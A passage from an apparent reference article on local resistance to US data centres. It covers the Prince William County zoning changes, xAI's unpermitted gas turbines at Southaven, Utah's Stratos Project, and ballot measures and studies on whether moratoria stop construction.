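The board's next decision suggests that a second vote would have gone against QTS. On 7 July, five days after QTS withdrew, the supervisors held a five-hour hearing on Dulles South, a proposal for 43 million square feet of data centres on 1,940 acres near the Loudoun County border, and rejected it 8–0 (WTOP, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*).

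Opponents therefore blocked the Digital Gateway after two and a half years of only delaying it. It is less clear whether they also caused some of the computing capacity to be moved elsewhere. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told the magazine that limited power and local opposition were pushing new investment towards Texas and the Midwest. But he was describing the whole market, and his comment does not show where QTS or Compass will spend the money they had set aside for Pageland Lane.

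### The end of by-right development

The Digital Gateway and Dulles South both needed a board vote because they lay outside the county's Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District. The county created this zone in 2016, near high-voltage lines, to attract the industry. Developers could build data centres by right, without a board vote, on office and industrial land inside it.

Weir tried to abolish the zone in October 2024, arguing that most of its remaining land was close to schools and that its power lines had run short of capacity. Bristow Beat's *Prince William Supervisors Vote to Keep Data Center Overlay District Intact* reported that the board rejected his plan. Kenny Boddye, another supervisor, later asked staff to start the process again, calling the zone "an outdated planning tool". In March 2026 the board began work on a new ordinance, paused it in May to consider objections and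 replaced it with a milder version in June.

Developers were mainly concerned about projects already under way. The local chapter of NAIOP, a commercial property association, wanted the county to protect rezoning and permit applications already submitted, and warned that outside agencies could hold up plans past any fixed deadline. Another critic said that some owners had paid higher property taxes for ten years because their land was in the zone, without benefiting from it. The June version protected more pending applications. It also allowed developers to apply for permits in several kinds of business and industrial district, up from one in the March draft.

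The Planning Commission considered the ordinance in July and held another hearing in September, after the county re-advertised the ordinance to make sure it met the public notice rules, according to the Prince William County Planning Commission's *Planning Commission Resolution* (2026). On 22 September the supervisors adopted the ordinance unanimously. Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that residents opposed to more data centres dominated the public comments and nobody from the industry spoke. The same day the board unanimously rejected a substation that the utility Dominion Energy had proposed on Vint Hill Road.

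A new data centre on office or industrial land now generally needs a special use permit, which the board can refuse after a public hearing. The ordinance closed the old zone to new land and reduced it to properties that qualify in one of five ways. Four are for owners who already had a county approval or a final ruling that they could build a data centre, and the fifth is for those who get an application accepted within 90 days of the vote. Prince William County's *DPA2026-00006* (2026), the official page on the change, says properties that stay in the zone can keep their by-right status.

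The ordinance therefore gives residents a new chance to block future projects but does little about the ones already on the way. The county has more than 40 data centres, with dozens more planned. The 90-day window also gives owners in the old zone a reason to apply sooner than they otherwise might have. It closes on 21 December 2026, and the county will publish a map of the properties that qualified only after that.

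The change would not have affected the Digital Gateway. Its land was zoned for farming, so the developers needed the board's approval with or without it. The ordinance matters more for people living near the county's existing office and industrial land, who previously had no board vote to influence. One such site may be Jiffy Lube Live, a large concert venue that the new rules could help save from redevelopment, according to *Prince William County Mulls Ending By-Right Data Center Development* (Kiser, 2026).

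## Data centres with their own power plants: Memphis, Southaven and Box Elder County

The Digital Gateway in Virginia would have needed a utility to build several new high-voltage lines. Some companies avoid waiting for such lines by generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas. xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, runs a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, for a data centre across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. O'Leary Digital, the company of the television investor Kevin O'Leary, plans a far larger plant in Box Elder County, Utah.

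xAI ran its turbines for months while opponents argued that it needed permits for them. O'Leary Digital has built nothing yet, but a state authority and the county approved its plan within ten days of each other, over the protests of hundreds of residents.

### Why companies make their own electricity

Small gas turbines can arrive on trailers long before a utility could finish extending the grid. xAI began installing them at Southaven in August 2025 and had at least 27 there by April 2026, according to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation that is suing the company.

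Generating power on site also addresses the common complaint that data centres raise other people's electricity bills. The Box Elder campus would make all its own power and put no pressure on the grid, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project*. A developer with its own plant can also choose a site for its access to gas. Knox and Cabrera (2026) reported in *5 things to know about MIDA* that the Utah site appealed to officials partly because the large Ruby pipeline runs nearby.

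People who live near these data centres also live near a power station. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The turbines are loud and run day and night, whereas backup generators mostly sit idle. The plant may also need a new gas pipeline, and water if it generates some of its power from steam.

A large gas plant generally needs its own air permit. In Utah the company first files a notice with the state's Division of Air Quality. The engineering review typically takes 150 to 200 days, according to Salt Lake Magazine. The division then publishes a draft permit, and residents have 30 days to comment and can ask for a hearing.

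An air permit is a weaker veto point than a rezoning vote because the decision depends on legal pollution limits. But the company has to disclose its expected emissions and wait for the permit, which opponents can challenge in court. Opponents lose these advantages if the regulator decides that the plant doesn't need a permit, as regulators did in Memphis and Southaven.

### Memphis and Southaven: turbines before permits

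xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in a disused factory in 2024. The local utility could not supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025 the site had 35 of them and no air permit, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the plant. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, took the view that it had no authority over portable turbines that stayed for less than a year.

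In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 megawatts. The permit allows them to emit up to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde a year.

That same month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it would not need permits for the turbines it planned at Southaven to supply Colossus 2, another Memphis data centre. The regulator classed each turbine as mobile because it sat on a trailer, and as temporary because it would stay for less than 12 months (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines at Southaven, with a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts.

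The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued on 14 April 2026 over the turbines that xAI had already installed without a permit, using a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators have not. They alleged that the 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged total at more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde. The higher figure may include turbines that arrived later or be based on longer running hours, and no court has ruled on either figure.

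Even the lower figure works out at about 3.4 tons a year for each megawatt, against 0.35 tons under the Memphis permit. The NAACP's figure is an estimate of what the turbines could emit, so their actual emissions may be lower. But catalytic controls remove most of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, so a tenfold difference between plants with and without them is plausible. If that difference is roughly right, the exemption made a large difference to the air around Southaven.

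The federal government sided with xAI. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit on constitutional grounds, and Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. The department also filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the case, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). xAI asked a federal appeals court to pause the lawsuit and told it that the American military relied on the company's Grok model for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

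On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had clearly stated its position to the company, but held that the court did not have to follow it. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and the regulator's advice may still help the company if the court sets a penalty.

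The size of any penalty could depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, which is little compared with the billions of dollars a very large data centre costs, so a company in a hurry might accept the penalty to start early. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum for a year would be more than $1.2 billion.

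In a separate case, residents near the Southaven plant filed a proposed class action in federal court in June 2026, saying that noise from the plant had reduced their quality of life and the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims.

Southaven is in Mississippi, so its residents cannot vote in Memphis, and the Memphis council has no say over a power plant in Southaven. The council can control new data centres in Memphis, and it began considering a pause after a fourth one surprised city leaders, as Blackmore (2026) reported in *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom*. A council meeting in early October ended in protests, calls to the police and a fist fight, according to Gainor and Reiss (2026) in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month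 pause on new data center development*.

On 20 October an 18-month moratorium failed in the Memphis council on a 6–6 vote. The council then voted to halt approvals for 135 days (West Kentucky Star, *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*). Counting from the vote, the halt lasts until early March 2027. It covers new approvals, so data centres already running in Memphis can continue. Neither of Brown's October rulings ordered xAI to switch off any turbines at Southaven.

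### Box Elder County: approval before the details

O'Leary Digital calls its Utah plan the Stratos Project. The project area covers about 40,000 acres of private land in the Hansel Valley, north of the Great Salt Lake, where ranchers graze livestock. Most of it would stay undeveloped, according to the governor's office, and all the landowners agreed to take part.

The state body behind the project is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), which Utah's legislature created in 2007 to support development around military bases. Within its project areas it can levy taxes, issue bonds and control land use much as a city can, but its board is appointed. The governor chooses five of the seven voting members, and the leaders of the two houses of the legislature choose one each. Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, chaired the board when it considered Stratos.

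MIDA justified its involvement by pointing to a military training range in the same county and to an Air Force request for sites with independent power and computing. The arrangement also benefits the developer, because MIDA's development rules apply to the land and MIDA set its energy tax for the data centres at 0.5 per cent, although it could have charged up to 6 per cent.

Carlisle (2026) reported in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* that the county commissioners met twice about the project before the public heard of it. In about an hour on 24 April 2026, the MIDA board unanimously approved the project plan, the development rules, an agreement with the developer and the tax, according to its draft minutes (MIDA, 2026). The plan could not take effect until Box Elder County consented.

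That gave the three county commissioners a veto. They postponed their decision for a week because they needed more time to review the project. On 4 May they met at the county fairgrounds and approved it unanimously while hundreds of people chanted "Shame!", according to Oil & Gas Watch.

Commissioner Lee Perry later said the commissioners had little power to stop the campus. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* explains that much of the county had no zoning and that the county had no rules on data centres. Perry's claim is partly convincing. The commissioners could certainly have refused the deal, and without the county's consent the developer would have lost MIDA's tax terms and its status as a MIDA project. But it might still have been able to build on unzoned land if it got the state permits.

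They also had a financial reason to agree. MIDA told them to expect at least $30 million a year in the first phase and about $108 million a year when the campus was complete. KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions* puts the initial figure at only $5.4 million a year.

A local government had resisted MIDA successfully before. Park City protected an open space where the authority wanted to put a hotel, so MIDA took its plans to neighbouring Wasatch County, which welcomed the project. A planned data centre can move in the same way, though few sites have so much land beside a large gas pipeline.

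### What the Utah plant would burn and drink

When the county voted, developers were talking about 9 gigawatts of generation, more than double Utah's average electricity use of about 4 gigawatts, according to KVNU. Five months later, an application for water rights described 11 clusters of data centres and a 7.5-gigawatt gas plant with fifteen 500-megawatt blocks, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. The developer has limited the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts after criticism from the governor, and says the campus will use other sources of power as it grows.

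Rob Davies, a professor at Utah State University, estimated in May that the project would give off 16 gigawatts of heat if it ran entirely on gas, and make nights in the region 8 to 12 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, according to Deseret News (2026). His analysis was preliminary, and the first phase would produce only a small part of that heat.

The main dispute is now over water. In May the governor's office said the campus would need about as much as a large office complex, because its cooling system would reuse the same fluid. According to the October application, the campus and its power plant would use about 987 acre-feet a year, or 880,000 gallons a day. O'Leary Digital says this is less than the ranch uses now, and that a pipeline would carry the unused water closer to the Great Salt Lake.

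Ben Abbott, an ecologist who runs a group campaigning for the lake, doubts that such a large plant can use so little water. He says it would have to generate 10 to 100 times as much power per gallon as the best existing plants. Engines can run with far less water than plants that make steam. KSL describes the blocks as combined-cycle plants, which use steam, but the consultants' report in the application describes reciprocating engines. Until the developer settles the design, nobody can properly check the water figure or the exhaust.

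### How opponents responded in Utah

Residents first objected through the water application process. More than 3,800 people paid $15 each to file protests in the spring, according to FOX 13 News' *Group files application to challenge Box Elder County data center approval*. O'Leary Digital withdrew its first application two days after the county vote and filed the longer one in October.

A new residents' group, Box Elder Accountability Referendum, tried to put the commissioners' two resolutions to a public vote, but the county attorney refused. Utah voters can overturn laws by referendum but not administrative acts, and the Daily Herald reported that he argued the resolutions were administrative because they only carried out an existing state law and a contract. He also said the county's consent was irrevocable.

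The group appealed in June, arguing that decisions about land, taxes and the environment on this scale amount to making law. The objection has some force, because on the attorney's reasoning, once the legislature has set up a process like MIDA's, voters cannot challenge a county's decision to join a particular project, however large. The case was still before a judge in September (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*), and the question did not reach the November ballot.

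The nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents filed a separate lawsuit in June against the officials who approved the plan. Three cases were pending by October, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*.

Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, had already lost their seats in the Republican primaries in June, as had Adams, MIDA's chair. Perry blamed the data-centre vote for his defeat. He said he would vote the same way again but would make state officials explain in public why they were "forcing it down our throat", according to FOX 13 News' *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties*. The developers said the election had no effect on their approvals. "Elections change personnel, they don't change the work in front of us," one statement read, according to KSL's *Data center developers move forward despite voter backlash*.

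The outgoing commissioners have since tightened the rules for other projects. In June they adopted a 180-day moratorium that exempted Stratos. On 2 December they banned new data centres that need at least 10 megawatts of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year, and zoned the land that had no zoning. Stratos can still go ahead, although the generating capacity in its application is 750 times the 10-megawatt limit.

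### Who was faster

| | Southaven | Box Elder County |
|---|---|---|
| Officials clear the way | July 2025, by an exemption | April and May 2026, by public votes |
| First turbines arrive | August 2025 | None by December 2026 |
| First lawsuit | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| First ruling on the main legal dispute | October 2026, for the opponents | Still pending in October 2026 |

The turbines at Southaven began to arrive about a month after the regulator exempted them from needing a permit. Because there was no permit application, residents had no draft permit to comment on. The NAACP sued after eight months, and a judge rejected the regulator's main reason for the exemption after about fourteen. The exemption for temporary turbines lasts less than twelve months, so a company could install turbines, run them and remove them before a court decided whether they had needed a permit.

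The ruling may matter more for the next plant than for Southaven. Developers who put turbines on trailers in Mississippi now know that a judge may not accept the regulator's position. In Southaven, a court can make xAI install controls and pay for the pollution, but residents have already breathed the exhaust.

In Utah the approvals came faster than the objections, but construction will take much longer. Residents had ten days between the two votes and could not vote the commissioners out until seven weeks after the second. If the county's consent is irrevocable, the commissioners who take office in January cannot withdraw it. In Prince William County, by contrast, the courts cancelled the old board's approval, and QTS would have needed the new board's approval.

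Opponents in Box Elder County have time that Southaven's did not, because a 7.5-gigawatt plant can't be delivered on trailers. O'Leary Digital had not applied for an air permit when the governor's office published its answers in May, and it still needs several state approvals. Waiting costs the company far less than it cost the owner of the Shoreham reactor, which had a finished plant standing idle, because O'Leary Digital is still paying only for studies and designs.

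The water decision is the next chance to stop or change the project. Opponents had filed more than 900 formal protests by the 1 December deadline, some with many signatures, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). One came from a canal company that holds major water rights, and another came from Utah's wildlife agency, which warned that the plan appeared to enlarge the existing water right.

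The state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, can consider whether there is enough water, the effect on other users, whether the developer can afford the project and whether it would harm public welfare. These grounds are broader than those for an air permit, so the project may be easier to block over its water right. Wilhelmsen will probably hold a hearing, and a decision can take up to 18 months. The losing side can challenge the decision in court.

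## Bans, pauses and ballot votes in the United States, and how much building they have stopped

Box Elder County first paused and then banned large data centres, but the project its residents had been fighting can still go ahead. Hundreds of other American local governments have restricted data centres, and many of their restrictions do not apply to the project that started the dispute. By October 2026 local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions, according to Miklian. They adopted 534 of these in 2026, 58 in 2025 and 11 earlier.

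About one American county in seven has therefore had at least one restriction somewhere inside it, though often only in a single city or township. Aton (2026) reported in August, in *Coming to a county near you*, that officials mostly designed the restrictions as pauses while they wrote development standards. Marshalltown, Iowa, stopped taking applications for four months, Santa Fe County in New Mexico paused construction for 18 months, and Independence County in Arkansas has a moratorium that runs through 2031. By October, governments had rescinded only six of the 603, let 19 expire and extended 46.

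Miklian found no recorded data-centre proposal in most of the counties (256 of 445). Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, and Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached nearby towns, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Boise, Idaho, had no applications for very large data centres when its council approved a moratorium a week after the November elections (Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

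A moratorium like Boise's carries little risk for officials, since there is no applicant to sue them and no promised tax revenue to lose. Its effect is also hard to measure, because a developer who reads the rules and looks elsewhere never files an application, so the project won't appear on any list of cancellations.

### State and federal pauses

State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that opponents elsewhere then turned to ballot measures. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a statewide ban on data centres that need 25 megawatts or more.

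New York went further than Maine. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the first statewide moratorium of its kind in the country. It covers only projects of 50 megawatts or more whose applications for state permits are incomplete. A broader bill in the legislature set the threshold at 20 megawatts. Aton found other governors and legislators hesitant to follow New York.

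That summer, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections. The pause stops projects at the step where residents normally have the least say.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez favour banning new data centres, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, but a federal pause has little momentum. The Trump administration wants to build data centres faster, and other federal proposals deal with electricity costs instead of construction.

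### The November 2026 ballot

On 3 November voters in dozens of towns and counties decided measures on data centres, and almost always chose the restrictive side. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 40 restrictive wins in 41 local measures. Miklian counted 42 out of 42. Sorting both lists into the same categories shows where they differ.

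| Question and result | Bonatesta | Miklian |
|---|---|---|
| Binding restriction, approved | 25 | 26 |
| Advisory vote for restrictions, approved | 2 | 3 |
| Binding permission or arrangement for development, rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory vote for development, rejected | 7 | 7 |
| Restriction, rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

The rejected restriction, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required a review of certain developments, including data centres. It probably fell outside Miklian's definition, which covered only questions specific to data centres. The lists must differ in other ways, because Miklian also has two more approved restrictions and draws on eight states where Ballotpedia has ten. One missing question may be from Janesville, Wisconsin, where voters demanded a say over any development costing more than $450 million on one site. The two lists agree on the 13 questions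 where voters turned down development or declined to endorse it.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures Ballotpedia listed. Its voters approved three full bans and eight partial ones, and in Wilmington they rejected four rezonings that would have let developers build data centres on residential land. Boulder City, Nevada, rejected a proposal to allow data centres on a tract in the desert. Perry, Ohio, chose a milder rule requiring developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees.

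Support for the restrictive side ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 per cent, with a median of 77.2 per cent, and it crossed party lines. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77 per cent of the two-party vote, 79.7 per cent backed restrictions. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7 per cent, 82.4 per cent did.

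These places don't represent the country as a whole, because a question about data centres tends to reach the ballot where people are already arguing about one, and opponents have more reason to collect signatures where they expect to win. But this doesn't explain why all seven advisory votes on supporting data centres also failed. Ten of Miklian's 42 questions were advisory, so their results aren't binding.

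Some binding votes can stop a project outright. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 per cent to 14, and the ban covered at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) in the California planning newsletter CP&DR. By 4 November, supporters of restrictions had won 46 of the 47 local votes held that year. Three more were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

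Polls also show opposition, though less strongly. In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025). A later poll found that 59 per cent opposed AI data centres in their own community (TechRadar, *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*). In an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

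The three polls asked different questions, so their figures do not show a trend. Someone who would not welcome a data centre may not oppose one either, and a person can support a pause but expect to accept the project later. An earlier survey found that most Americans supported building data centres in general but were sceptical about having one in their own community. The ballot majorities are larger than any of the poll figures, presumably because people have firmer views about a project or site they know.

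### Counting "blocked or delayed" projects

The most quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that advises clients on the political risks to large data-centre projects. Data Center Watch's analysts collect information on disputes from local news, government filings, petitions and social media.

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counts a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. A project counts as delayed if something has disrupted the original timetable, such as a lawsuit, a longer review or a temporary refusal, but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, the project counts as delayed. If the developer withdraws and then proposes something similar nearby, Data Center Watch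 treats the new proposal as a separate project and still counts the old one as blocked.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | At least 12 | $64 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025, including the row above | At least 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
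| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives two totals for 2025, so both are included here. The spring 2025 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*. The figures for spring 2026, the latest quarter in the series, come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

A few very large projects account for much of the dollar totals. Of the $64 billion in the first report, $18 billion was for blocked projects, and $14 billion of that was a single project by the developer Tract in Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and in August announced a similar project in the same area, with the mayor's support. By the definitions used in this reference, Tract's opponents rerouted the project and may not have reduced building at all. More than half of the $46 billion for delayed projects was Prince William County's Digital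 Gateway, which opponents eventually blocked.

The delayed column also includes projects that had won local approval. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion data centre in October 2024 by three votes to two, and Fort Worth's city council approved another that September. Both were still counted as delayed because they needed a power connection or further permits, and opponents were still looking for ways to stop them.

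The totals also measure what developers said they would invest, not what they lost. A developer who has only an option on the land has spent very little of the planned investment. It is also unclear how much of the disruption came from opposition. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, because infrastructure, utilities, regulation and the market also hold projects up. It benefits commercially when political risk looks serious, but it states its definitions openly enough for others to check what it included.

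According to TechSpot, the 45 projects from spring 2026 were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. This does not mean that opponents disrupt half of all data centres, because a firm that looks for disputes will probably hear of contested projects sooner than uncontested ones.

The same caution applies to the number of opposition groups. It rose from 142 in the first report, which searched only 28 states, to 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later (Fortune (2026)). Some of that growth must reflect wider searching. By the end of June the count had grown only slightly, to 843.

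Counts of cancellations alone are much smaller. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the research service Heatmap Pro found two projects cancelled over local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a figure of more than 20 for the first few months of 2026. Heatmap Pro, now called Relae, counted 16 in the third quarter, more than double the seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). If Relae used the same counting rules, cancellations were less frequent over the summer than in the early months of 2026.

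*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the value of the projects halted in that third quarter at $64 billion, which is the same as Data Center Watch's first total only by coincidence. Johnson's article gives the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, presumably a mistake for $271 billion.

### When counties act

Miklian's study is the most careful so far of the restrictions' effects. It covers 2,191 projects from three public lists and federal air-permit records, with entries for the same campus merged. By October 2026, 27 per cent of the 703 counties with these projects had adopted a restriction, compared with 10 per cent of counties with no recorded project.

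Miklian followed 274 counties with a known date for their first data centre announcement, and 2,507 counties with no project, month by month until their first restriction, if any. Of the 274 counties, 33 adopted their first restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it, nine in the next six months, and twelve in the year after that.

Other things were changing at the same time, notably the national mood in 2026, so Miklian compared counties within the same calendar month. In each of the first six months after an announcement, a county was 1.76 percentage points more likely to adopt its first restriction than a county without an announcement. The difference fell to 0.38 points in the next six months and was 0.49 after that. The increase of 1.76 points is large, because only about one county in a thousand adopted a first restriction in an average month. Even so, most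 counties adopted no restriction; 33 of 274, or 12 per cent, did.

Miklian also tested whether restrictions spread through opposition groups that work in more than one county. After one county acted, neighbouring counties that shared a group with it were 5.76 percentage points more likely to follow in any of the next three months. But the estimate is based on five adoptions, and its 95 per cent interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.22 to 12.73. Miklian presents the spillover as a finding in the abstract but calls the test inconclusive in the body of the paper, which is the safer reading.

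The role of local news is similarly uncertain. Journalists had reported on a project by the month it was first announced in 60 per cent of counties with at least three news outlets and 40 per cent of other counties, so residents with more local press are more likely to hear in time. But early coverage made no visible difference to what councils did. Over the following five months, 11 of the 82 counties with early coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of the 82 without it.

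### Whether early restrictions stop construction

Miklian then asked whether projects in counties with early restrictions were less likely to get built. For 110 of the 898 projects with a known county and month of announcement, the county or a local government inside it adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026 builders had started work on 18 of these 110, or 16 per cent, and on 370 of the other 788, or 47 per cent.

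Most of that 31-point gap comes from when developers announced the projects, so it is weaker evidence that restrictions work than it appears. Local governments adopted nearly all their restrictions in 2026, so most of the projects they caught early were new. Developers had announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, which left at most ten months to begin construction. Few data centres get from announcement to construction that fast, even without a moratorium.

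A made-up example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose restrictions have no effect, and builders have started 60 per cent of older projects and 10 per cent of this year's. If 80 of 100 projects under restrictions are new, builders will have started 8 new ones and 12 old ones, or 20 per cent. If only 20 of 100 projects without restrictions are new, builders will have started 2 new ones and 48 old ones, or 50 per cent. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the projects' ages.

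Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size. The gap shrank to 7.89 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more. These results are consistent with early restrictions preventing or delaying a fair number of starts, but also with no effect. Using windows of three, nine and twelve months instead of six gave gaps in the same direction, and those intervals also included zero.

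Several features of the data could hide a real effect. A city's moratorium is counted as applying to every project in its county, including those outside the city limits, where it has no force. Of the 18 projects that started construction, two broke ground before the restriction, one is known to have started after it, and Miklian could not establish the starting month of the other 15.

Other features of the data could exaggerate the effect of restrictions. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects (22 per cent), compared with 9 per cent of the rest. But ten of those 24 cancellations came before the restriction and six came in the same month, so the restriction clearly came first in only eight cases. A project in financial trouble, or without a grid connection, may fail at about the time a council acts, whatever the council decides.

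Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had organised first. The most surprising result came from comparing the 110 projects by whether anyone had recorded a protest or other opposition in the county before its first restriction.

| | Opposition recorded first | No opposition recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 71 | 39 |
| Construction started | 17 | 1 |
| Adjusted gap in starts, compared with the other 788 projects | 1.35 points fewer | 20.16 points fewer |

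The difference between the two groups is 18.81 points, with an interval from 6.67 to 31.12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Miklian suggests an explanation: residents often organise once a developer files for a permit, because until then they have nothing definite to oppose. By that time, a moratorium on new applications may not cover the project. A council that acts before anyone protests is probably dealing with a project at an earlier stage.

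The restrictions may have stopped less building than it appears. Projects that nobody has protested against may be the vaguest ones, with no builder or power supply, and many of those would never have started anyway. The group of unprotested projects is also small, and identifying them depends on four lists of protests that cover some places better than others.

Miklian concludes that residents are more likely to stop a data centre if they act within six months of its announcement, but the evidence is weaker than this advice suggests. The timing results show when councils tend to act, but the construction results don't settle whether acting then makes a difference. Only 15 of the 110 projects had a full year of follow-up, so a clearer answer will take more time.

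### Why a pause often spares the project that provoked it

Birmingham's moratorium covered only applications filed after 3 March 2026 for sites of 20 megawatts or more, according to Miklian. It did not cover two projects, an expansion by DC Blox and an "AI factory" by the computing company Nebius. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications for data centres and battery storage but expressly exempted a Nebius project that it was already reviewing.

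Councils that exempt existing projects from a pause do so partly to respect the rights that come with a permit. They also want to avoid lawsuits, and developers who have already spent money on an application are the most likely to sue. Some council members want the project and its taxes, and pausing only future applications lets them respond to angry residents without losing it. New York's order also exempts complete applications.

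Residents who wanted time to write better rules get something from such a pause. Those who wanted to stop the particular project do not.

Some local governments have acted against pending projects. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents formed Don't Dump Data in Peculiar to oppose a $1.5 billion proposal from Diode Ventures. The town sent the proposal back to its planners, and in October 2024 it removed data centres from its zoning ordinance. The removal was easier because Diode had no approved rezoning to defend. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it.

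### Where refused projects go

"Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate," Professor Aldrich said in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. Tract, for example, returned to the Buckeye area three months after withdrawing.

A developer can also return to the same site with a plan that needs fewer approvals. In Henrico County, Virginia, planners postponed a 195,000-square-foot data centre by DC Blox over noise and appearance, and the company withdrew it in November 2024. Three months later it proposed a 65,000-square-foot building behind a storage facility, further from homes and on a part of the property that needed no rezoning. The new plan would therefore avoid the rezoning vote that had helped neighbours against the larger building.

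Officials seem to expect developers to try nearby places if they are turned away. Superior and Harpersville both adopted moratoria because of proposals in neighbouring communities. As more places do this, developers will have fewer alternatives, but there are still plenty. Roughly six in seven counties have had no restriction, although only some of those have a power line strong enough for a data centre.

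Nobody has yet measured how often blocked projects move elsewhere. Data Center Watch counts a nearby refiling as a new project, so its totals can't show this, and Miklian's inventory does not link a cancelled project to the developer's next one. The freeway revolts suggest this is worth measuring, because routes drifted towards neighbourhoods with fewer graduates. Data centres might drift towards counties with less local news, where residents hear of them later, but this is a guess.

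### Whether the country is building less

Many American data centres are late. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects due to open that year, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts, and expected 30 to 50 per cent to be delayed (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In July the forecast was still that up to half of the year's capacity could be late. SemiAnalysis disputes that half of it is behind schedule, but agrees that some projects are late or cancelled.

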